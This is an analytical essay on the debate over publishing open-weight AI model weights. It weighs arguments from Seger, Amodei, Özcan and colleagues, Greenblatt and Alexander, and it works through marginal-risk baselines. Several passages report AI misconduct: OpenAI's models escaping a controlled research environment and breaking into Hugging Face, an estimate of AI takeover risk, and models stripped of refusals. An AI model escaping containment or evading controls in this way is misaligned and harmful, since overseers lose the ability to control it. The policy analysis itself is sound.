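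This comparison holds up well for education. Students can run an open-weight model, measure what happens inside it and see how fine-tuning changes it. Businesses can adapt the model without asking permission, much as companies and volunteers built many operating systems on the Linux kernel, the open core that manages a computer's hardware. Seger and colleagues expect openness to help most with this kind of progress, finding new uses for an existing model.

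Public fault-finding can work for models too. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, the host Daniel Filan gave the example of KataGo, an open program that plays the board game Go at a very high level. Researchers discovered that a weak opponent could beat it by playing in ways it handled badly. Over several rounds, KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem, and the researchers tested the fixes and published the results. Seger, Filan's guest, called this kind of exchange a huge benefit of open development. The example also shows that a model's faults can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often fix a bug by correcting the faulty lines, but KataGo's developers had to keep checking whether each fix had worked.

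Open weights differ from open-source software partly because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Seger said in a Carnegie Council podcast that many of the harms of release require only the weights, while many of the benefits also require the training code and details of how the developer built the model. If she is right, a weights-only release gives the public most of the risk but only part of the benefit expected from open source.

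Flaws are also harder to fix in a model than in ordinary software. According to Seger and colleagues, a software patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A model's developer may not know what causes a flaw, and further training may make a bad answer rarer without eliminating it. Even a good fix does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Developers who build on open-source software often fail to install updates too, but even honest users may have a reason to refuse a model update. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art, which a safer version might not allow.

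The comparison with Linux also makes contributing to AI sound easier than it is. A volunteer with an ordinary computer can improve part of Linux and send the change back to the project. *Open for Business* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) argues that AI differs from traditional software because it relies on expensive resources that a few large companies hold. Volunteers can improve a released model by fine-tuning it, but they usually can't afford to train its successor.

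Critics also object that a research paper describes an ability, whereas a published model is the ability. Siegel agrees that this difference is real, but replies that a scientific result can also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that society does not respond by classifying physics. Governments do classify some physics, however, including the design of nuclear weapons, while leaving nearly all the rest open. His example therefore supports openness as the normal practice, with exceptions for unusually dangerous knowledge. Seger reaches much the same view. On AXRP she called open-sourcing "overwhelmingly good" and wanted a careful decision only about a small number of highly capable models.

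The history of software therefore supports the claims about learning, adaptation and finding faults. It gives much less support to the claim that openness makes models safer, because openness made software safer only when repairs worked and users wanted to install them.

### Who controls the most capable models

On the Carnegie Council podcast, Seger described the dispute as a high-stakes question of control, without first taking a side. If a few large companies keep the most capable models to themselves, they can shut everyone else out of a very profitable industry and make decisions that affect people who had no say. If they publish the weights, some of that control may pass to people who want to do harm.

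Konwinski (2026) argues for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, while acknowledging that the leaders of the big laboratories are often thoughtful people facing hard problems. He wrote it after Anthropic reversed a decision that had angered him. He objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make, which he thinks would have been a problem even if it had decided well. Better judgement inside a laboratory does not resolve this objection, since people outside would still have no say. An essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further, calling concentrated power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access to the technology can reduce.

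Seger and colleagues distinguish control over how people apply a model from control over what developers build next. Publishing weights does a lot to spread the first kind of control. A charity can adapt a model to a neglected language, and a company can build a product that the original developer would never have approved. Publication does less to spread the second kind because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. It can also strengthen the original developer, which can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The outsiders who gain influence aren't representative of the public. Seger and colleagues note that open-source communities remain fairly uniform in wealth, culture, gender and location, despite their efforts to include more people.

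The signatories partly recognise this, since they also ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. Those measures address shortages that remain after weights are published. The argument about power would be stronger for open release combined with these measures than for open release alone.

Brookings warns that a market with only a few closed suppliers invites regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Seger sees less danger in safety rules that apply only above a certain size or ability, because the largest companies would bear the cost while smaller ones could catch up. That works only if the threshold rises as cheap models improve, since small developers would otherwise eventually cross it too. She considers the best argument for corporate control to be that a government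 can supervise three or four holders of an extremely dangerous model more easily than thousands, though she is not sure she believes this argument.

So the argument from concentrated power is a good reason to worry about a future in which every highly capable model is closed, but it does not require every such model to be open. Several competent open-weight models, somewhat behind the best closed ones, would give customers an alternative and let outsiders build things that the leading companies dislike. Neither Konwinski nor the signatories answer the hard question of how far behind these models could fall before this protection became worthless.

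### Sovereignty and foreign releases

"Sovereignty" has at least two meanings in this debate. The signatories use it for both an organisation's control over its own systems and the strength of the United States. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, an open-source developer, argues that digital sovereignty depends on who controls the software, not where it comes from. By that standard, a Brazilian ministry running Qwen in its own data centre has more sovereignty than one that sends its documents to an American service. Such a ministry might fear a repeat of June, when the US government took Anthropic's models off the market and foreign customers had no say.

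A country that downloads a model can keep using it and keep control of its data, but the download does not give it the means to make the next model, and the ministry would still need imported chips. Those gaps matter less for a routine task such as translating letters, which an old model can keep doing for years. They matter a lot in cybersecurity, where attackers may have a newer model than the country does.

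Any one government also has limited power over developers in other countries. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a US ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. The voluntary scheme of August has no influence over Chinese developers either. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls may delay a rival but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt models.

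Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models with the heavy US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs left Americans with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese manufacturers advanced faster in the rest of the world. The comparison is fair for foreign markets, because users in Nairobi or Jakarta would have no reason to obey an American ban. It works less well for the US market, because customs officers can't stop a downloaded file the way they can stop a car at a port.

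Foreign competition is probably the best argument against a domestic ban on models that people can already get from abroad. It is weaker when the restricted model is better than anything published elsewhere. In July 2026, by Moonshot's own account, its K3 model was still behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Publishing Fable 5's weights would have given people everywhere something that no Chinese laboratory was offering, and withholding them preserved that gap for a time. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best work, which Beijing could stop. Supporters of release who rely on this argument should therefore name the foreign model and show that it is about as capable as the one in question.

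## The case for testing first and withholding the most dangerous models

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Dario Amodei explained on Anthropic's website why his company had not signed the letter against "premature restrictions". He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 that developers should test models before release and withhold the most dangerous weights. Supporters of this view disagree about how dangerous a model must be before a developer should withhold it, and about whether governments should act before serious harm occurs.

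### Amodei's statement

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that open release hardly matters to this fear because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models "potentially" carry more of these risks than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

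Developers lose control of a model once others download its weights, and few people dispute this. Amodei says testing should settle whether this leads to more harm and whether developers can reduce the risk. He mentions one possible remedy, modular training, in which developers train a model in separable parts. Anthropic has studied it with the research company AE Studio.

Amodei proposes that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, and require sufficiently capable models to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Only the tests deal directly with misuse. The other two measures mainly address his fear of authoritarian governments. He wants to deter distillation because it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. A critic at Techdirt (2026) overlooks this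 in objecting that a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and would only hobble cheaper competitors. A crackdown would indeed do little to stop criminals, but its merits depend more on one's view of the contest with China than on anything about open weights.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help attackers quickly while the defence takes years, as it did even under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

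The signatories hedged their claim about safety more than this reply implies, and neither side cites a measurement. Amodei wants rigorous pre-release testing to provide one. Such testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but it can show little about how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond, which is also part of his question.

### What the tests would cover

Anthropic had published a fuller proposal in June, which asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay any that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). One condition for coverage was training with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* lists four areas for the outside auditors to examine: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of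 control and automated AI research. Amodei compared the scheme to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, and said the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed".

The US government effectively reversed the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It could not have done so if the weights had been published, so testing has to catch an open model's dangers before release. That testing also has to be more demanding. Testers of a closed model can examine the product as the company will run it, with its filters in place, but testers of an open model have to consider what a skilled person could turn it into by removing its refusals and training it further.

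The compute threshold is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's argument. He worries about distillation because, he says, it needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch. A developer might therefore produce a dangerous model by distilling a stronger one, while staying below 10²⁵ operations. In his July statement he wrote of "sufficiently capable" models, which avoids the problem but requires somebody to measure a model's ability before deciding whether the rules cover it.

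Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without an agreement, American tests would not affect the next Chinese release. Export controls on chips are part of his answer, since he expects them to hamper the training of models that American law doesn't cover.

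### Whether a test would amount to a ban

Mandatory testing is "functionally a ban", argues Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, because officials would have to review models before anyone could release them, and progress would stay inside the large companies. As an example of what people value in open weights, Iaso describes running a Qwen model at home to summarise chat messages. Anthropic's threshold would almost certainly exempt that model. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at

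operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

and the model in question has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its developer would have to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, far more text than developers use for such a model. So the objection fails for the small models that most people download, though it may hold for the largest ones.

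Scott Alexander raised the harder problem in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He called Amodei's statement ambiguous because in it Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. As far as Alexander could tell, Amodei did not say what should happen then and left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. If open models soon fail the test and nothing can make them pass, the rule would effectively ban them, even though it doesn't mention a ban.

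How far this is true depends on what counts as passing. If a closed model and an equally capable open model could both give a hacker real help, and regulators judge ability alone, both fail, and companies such as Anthropic lose their best products too. If regulators judge the risk that remains after safeguards, the closed model may pass because its developer can filter requests and ban accounts, while the open one fails. Amodei wants testing to show whether the risk "can be mitigated", which suggests he favors the second standard. Under that standard, a rule worded identically for everyone would mainly restrict open models.

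That would not make it unfair if the open version really is more dangerous. But closed models are less secure than the comparison assumes. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting it to a small private trial. Lambert thinks people have greatly exaggerated the contrast between insecure open weights and safe APIs. In a fair test, evaluators would have to attack a closed model's filters as hard as they attack an open model's refusals, and count the leaks they find. Even so, a company can close a leak it knows about.

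Open models can also pass the tests, as K3 might have done in July given its comparatively weak hacking results. A developer can try to leave out a dangerous ability, as Moonshot says it did with K3.1 Pro. If defences improve, an ability that is dangerous now may become tolerable later. Amodei's proposal is therefore a conditional ban on some open models, not on all of them. Its supporters should acknowledge that it may stop a growing number of models, and that for some of them no known safeguard would be enough.

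Two weeks before Amodei's statement, Lambert wrote that he feared the US government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Once such reviews existed, he expected the capability limit to rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed companies lobby better. No such ban had come by early December 2026, and the White House scheme of August left open models alone after release. The limit could still rise too slowly under any future law, so a fixed date for revising it would be a sensible precaution.

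Other critics worry more about the burden of testing than about failing. Techdirt argues that legally required tests can turn into costly box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks said that "a DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn's example shows that competition can survive inspection, but it does not settle the matter for open weights, because a restaurant that fails can clean its kitchen and reopen, while an open developer may only be able to fix a failure by making the model less capable.

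In the same exchange, Amodei said that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, and that he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models". The exemptions address much of the complaint about cost for start-ups, but they do less for a medium-sized company that wants to publish a model close to the frontier. Lambert recounts that a representative of one such company, Reflection AI, asked at a meeting in June for open models to be exempted based on their capabilities. Amodei also wants to exempt less capable models, so the two sides may disagree mostly about how capable a model can be and still be exempt.

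### The earlier case for withholding

Seger and colleagues made the general argument in 2023, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, well before K3 or the dispute over Chinese models. They expected some near-future models to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and said developers should not open-source those models, at least at first.

They asked developers to assess each model's risks before deciding whether to release its weights, including the risk that someone would fine-tune it for misuse. When the danger was high, developers could give selected researchers access or widen access in stages instead of releasing the weights openly. Standards bodies would work out which parts of a model were safe to publish, and governments would step in when the stakes were high enough.

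Amodei's proposal keeps nearly all of this, including the exemption for ordinary models. The weakness of the 2023 version was that Seger and colleagues did not set the level of ability at which the exception should begin, leaving that to later assessments and standards. This makes their forecast about the near future hard to check, because when supporters of release say the dangerous models never came, critics can reply that they are about to.

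### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, a procedure in which the danger a model poses determines how many people can get its weights. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank share sensitive records. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

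The scheme divides the decisions among several groups. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would set the risk thresholds and publish the testing methods. Specialists in biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure would describe the threats to test for, perhaps through standing panels like the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Developers would assess risks to the agreed standard and run the restricted channels, and governments would enforce the rules. The scheme does not say who would make the final decision if an institute and a developer interpreted the same results differently, which is the point a company with a finished model is most likely to contest.

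Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks "can be effectively mitigated". They suggest presenting this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about safety to the evidence for them. In their view, the absence of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open models are safe, and waiting for clear harm before withholding a model could be a serious mistake.

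OpenAI came fairly close to this standard with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter version of their argument, that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. So a developer can test an open model in a suitably hostile way before release, but voluntary testing may achieve little, because a careful company that finds a problem and holds back can't stop a rival from publishing a similar model.

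Özcan and colleagues offer another, weaker example. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in chemistry and biology, while DeepSeek freely published a model that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks do not measure dangerous knowledge of biology, and Özcan and colleagues admit that the two sets of tests do not correspond, so DeepSeek's model could have been better overall and still less useful to a terrorist.

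The biggest difficulty is showing that risks have been "effectively mitigated". Özcan and colleagues concede that research on tamper-resistant safeguards and on erasing dangerous knowledge from models is at an early stage. They point to thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face that people have modified to remove refusals. Until such methods work, no developer of a very dangerous open model could produce the evidence they ask for. Tiered release would then give researchers more access than an outright refusal would, but it would make no difference to the general public.

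### Greenblatt's weighing of lives

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks open release is more dangerous than most of its supporters do, but he still declines to campaign against it. In 2025, soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, he considered the effects of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that this would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

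An expected number is an average over many possible outcomes, and in most of them nobody dies. Greenblatt's figure comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He put the increase in that chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

so the rest must come from the "somewhat more" and from the possibility of worse pandemics. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

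Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm, because he fears a much worse outcome in which AI systems eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people. Open weights might lower the risk of a takeover by helping safety research outside the large companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

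By his own figures, open models would have to help only a little to offset the deaths they cause. If AI kills 20% of about 8 billion people in expectation, that is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent as many as it caused if it reduced this toll by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill a thousand times fewer people, the same year would have to reduce the toll by about 6%, which is a large reduction to expect from some extra research.

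But a harm as small as this benefit could undermine the argument. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models may help outsiders to advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the risk of a takeover by one part in 16,000 more than the safety research lowered it, open release would cause twice as many deaths as he estimates from bioterrorism alone. Nobody has measured either effect. He says that his conclusion depends on answers to difficult quantitative questions that he does not fully justify, so it is reasonable to treat it as a considered guess.

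His practical advice is modest for the same reason. He would not advocate release at this level because he considers it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it released such a model without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. He also thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not fight these releases, because open models are popular and opposing them would lose political support needed elsewhere. He does want companies to test their models, keep their safety promises, leave hazardous virology data out of training and support better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

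Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful at higher levels of ability. He names models that make the development of better AI methods perhaps 1.5 times as fast, models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, and models that significantly speed up the work of expert weapons researchers. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so anyone using his argument to defend a release in late 2026 would first have to show that the model is below those limits.

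### Alexander's argument for waiting

Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral about open weights. He thinks they are the only way for an AI to truly be its user's property, and that they might make the difference between living as free yeomen and as "corporate serfs". He also thinks they probably won't be sustainable in the long run. His argument for leaving them alone in the meantime depends on several premises.

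This case relies partly on the best closed models staying about six months ahead of the best open ones. If a dangerous open model is coming, and developers have learned to make closed models safe, those closed models give everyone six months to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the lead in hacking ability is somewhat shorter and less steady than that. Import AI (2026) reports that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Six months is still a reasonable estimate, but there is less reason to expect it to last.

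Another of Alexander's premises is that the public hates to pay for protection against a coming disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first small one. Campaigning early is therefore worthwhile only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Crime with open models, by contrast, would be visible. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but he thinks governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

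Alexander reasons similarly about bioterrorism, though he finds it scarier. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and in a published list of attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A poisoner who would have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks that would be enough to make the government "ban everything".

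The last premise is that safety advocates who demanded an early ban would use up their goodwill and lose anyway, because powerful companies support open weights. Alexander thinks advocates should state their prediction honestly and save their effort for dangers that give no warning. He adds that supporters of open weights might turn out to be right, and that the potential benefits are large enough for them to deserve the chance to try.

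Alexander concedes that ability may rise faster than warnings arrive. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody might attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If attempts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none happens in a period of t years is

P(no warning) = e^(−r × t)

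Suppose there is one alarming attempt a year on average. The chance of no warning is then about 37% if the dangerous increase takes a year, and about 78% if it takes three months. Alexander replies that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With four attempts a year, the chance over three months falls to about 37%, but on these invented figures that still leaves more than a one in three chance that the first attack anyone notices is catastrophic.

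He also replies that hacking alone will get people's attention. An incident in July gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled research environment and broke into Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, as Kahn recounts. The White House scheme that followed in August was voluntary. The break-in is an imperfect test of what would follow a deadly attack with an open model, since nobody died and the models were closed. Still, Alexander expects early shocks of this kind to cause panic, and this one did not do so in Washington.

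Alexander does not address a further difficulty. A ban passed after the first serious harm would stop the publication of stronger models in the country that passes it, but people would still have the copies on their computers, and publishers abroad could keep releasing models. Waiting is safe only if the strongest open model available when that first harm occurs cannot cause the catastrophe. This is less likely if models improve quickly.

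### What would change each author's mind

| Author | Policy for now | Reason to restrict more | Reason to restrict less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Test every sufficiently capable model before release | A model fails tests for cyber, biological or alignment risk | Tests show that a model's risk is low or that its developer can reduce it |
| Özcan and colleagues | Match access to the danger each model poses | A model crosses a threshold set for a particular threat | Safeguards that survive tampering, or better ways to trace misuse |
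| Greenblatt | Neither promote nor campaign against release | A model greatly speeds up AI research or expert weapons research, or can survive on its own | Researchers largely solve the problem of keeping AI under control |
| Alexander | Leave open models alone | A first serious harm | Defenders cope better than he expects |

Some of these policies are compatible. Alexander is willing to support good policies that happen to damage open weights, as long as their supporters admit the damage, so he could back Amodei's tests without asking for a ban. Greenblatt wants companies to evaluate their models, and would see less value in open weights if closed developers gave safety researchers better access. A company like Anthropic could therefore weaken his argument for open release by giving more researchers access to its models, without any new law.

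Proposals differ on how to handle a model that looks dangerous in tests but has not yet hurt anyone. If testers found that moderately skilled people broke into far more networks once they had the weights and had removed the refusals, Amodei would want the government to be able to block publication. Özcan and colleagues would limit the weights to vetted users or withhold them. Greenblatt would also consider the model's effect on AI research. Alexander would predict harm but wait for it to happen before acting.

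Conversely, an attack can cause alarm but reveal little about the model. If someone killed two people after consulting an open model that told them nothing they could not have found in a library, testers would have no new reason to restrict it, because the deaths would not show that the model had made the attack any easier. Alexander expects the government to ban open models anyway. He may be right about how politicians would behave, but the attack would be a poor reason for a ban.

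## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

An attack that an open model did nothing to make easier adds nothing to the model's marginal risk, which can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is measured against a baseline, which is a forecast. It has to cover what attackers would do with other tools if the developer kept the weights private, and what other developers would publish in the meantime. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. Two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk because they assume different baselines.

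The appeal of measuring marginal risk is largely practical. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate with much confidence how likely an AI model makes one, but testers can often tell whether people do better with a new model than with an old one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the approach sensible in general and note that the nuclear and transport industries already use it. One principle in European transport regulation, for instance, is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

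### The six steps, applied to faked intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One case they work through is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. They wrote in February 2024, so the facts below date from then.

1. The threat: who would do what, and with what resources. The people involved are mostly individuals, or groups that meet on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They target people they know as well as public figures.

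2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models. People had used Photoshop for it for years, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

3. Existing defences: what already limits the harm. The older software ran on ordinary devices and had spread widely, so restricting it achieved little. Social media platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated removals between them.

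4. Evidence of added risk: what open models change, given the answers so far. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and people without technical skill found the results much easier to use than Photoshop. Companies that ran closed image services could enforce rules against such pictures. Several incidents had already harmed identifiable victims.

5. Ease of defending: whether society can adapt to the new risk. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so recalling them was hopeless. Kapoor and colleagues thought that action against specially adapted models, and against distribution of the images, was both feasible and justified.

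6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what the analysis takes for granted. Here, it assumes that people will keep misusing models that are already public, even if later ones have robust safeguards, and that some small or encrypted platforms will not cooperate.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open image models posed considerable marginal risk and that defending against it would be hard.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using language models to search software for security flaws, judging the marginal risk to be low. Automated tools for this had been available to attackers for years, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Closed models offered limited protection, since a request to find a flaw may well come from the software's owner. ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both identified the problem when shown the same faulty code.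 The judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to such tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

That assumption looks much less reliable now. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023. The 2024 verdict is therefore weak evidence about a model published today. But because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, a reader can see exactly which part of the analysis to redo.

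Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse. Six described the threat clearly. Only one provided full evidence of added risk, two provided partial evidence, and four provided none. Three stated their uncertainties and assumptions.

The one complete study concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It found, as a baseline, that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums examined, and that most of the generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion family of models. By contrast, a study of disinformation showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but the study left out the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper, which made the general argument for withholding some models, scored poorly on malicious software.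 It did not compare open models with web searches or with closed models whose safeguards users had bypassed.

These scores are the judgement of Kapoor and colleagues, who picked one study for each threat and did not require it to make any comparison. The scores therefore give good reason not to treat those papers as proof of marginal risk, but they are a poor guide to the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the framework cannot account for misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

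### One model, three baselines

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year and that each success costs a victim $100,000. With only web search they succeed 2% of the time, with an older open model 5%, and with a new open model, M, 6%. A closed model would raise their success rate to 8% if it always cooperated, but its safeguards stop three criminals in four, who then go back to web search. The success rate for criminals who rely on the closed model is therefore

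0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.5%

With M, victims lose $6 million a year. M's marginal risk depends on the baseline from which it is measured.

| Baseline | Success rate | Yearly loss without M | Marginal risk of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Closed model with imperfect safeguards | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Older open model | 5% | $5 million | $1 million |

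A critic's claim that M triples the losses and a supporter's claim that it raises them by a fifth could both be true, because they use different comparisons. The middle row depends heavily on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If they stopped only one criminal in ten, the closed model would give a success rate of 7.4%, and M would be less dangerous than a product already on sale. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer.

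No row in the table quite describes the developer's decision, because criminals can use all of these tools. They would try the closed model first and turn to the best open model when it refused. Their success rate would then be

without M: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 5% = 5.75%

with M: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 6% = 6.5%

The release would cost victims $750,000 a year, which is less than any figure in the table. This is the right comparison for a developer choosing between publishing M and shelving it. A developer that would otherwise sell M through a service should compare publication with that service, including its safeguards. A government that wants to know whether AI has made fraud worse needs the first row, because it is asking about the older open model and the closed one as well as M.

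OpenAI's 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss show the same effect with real figures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, and about the same as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Compared with those open models, gpt-oss added little. But the best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Someone comparing them with a beginner without AI would take the same results as a sign that near-expert knowledge had become free to download.

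*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two ends of this range. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by including only technology from 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. According to the paper, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The table below draws on excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected from company frameworks as they stood in October 2025.

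| Company | What the framework compares a model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" |
| Google DeepMind | Public models of similar ability with weaker security |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards |

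Amazon's comparison may be close to a pre-AI baseline, though "existing tools" could include other models. The other companies' baselines are mostly post-AI, so the same release could pass one company's test and fail another's.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose that each new open model raises the risk by 5% over its level just before the release. If the risk starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

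Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Yet each developer can honestly report an increase of 5%, because each measures from the level of risk after the previous release.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

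The middle column alone would not show that anything had changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns about this accumulation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep".

The 63% figure holds only if every release adds risk and nothing else changes. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, ten rounds would leave it about 2% lower than at the start. A tenth model that can do nothing the ninth could not may add almost no risk. So anyone who uses the objection against a real series of releases has to show that the releases raised the risk and that defences did not keep pace.

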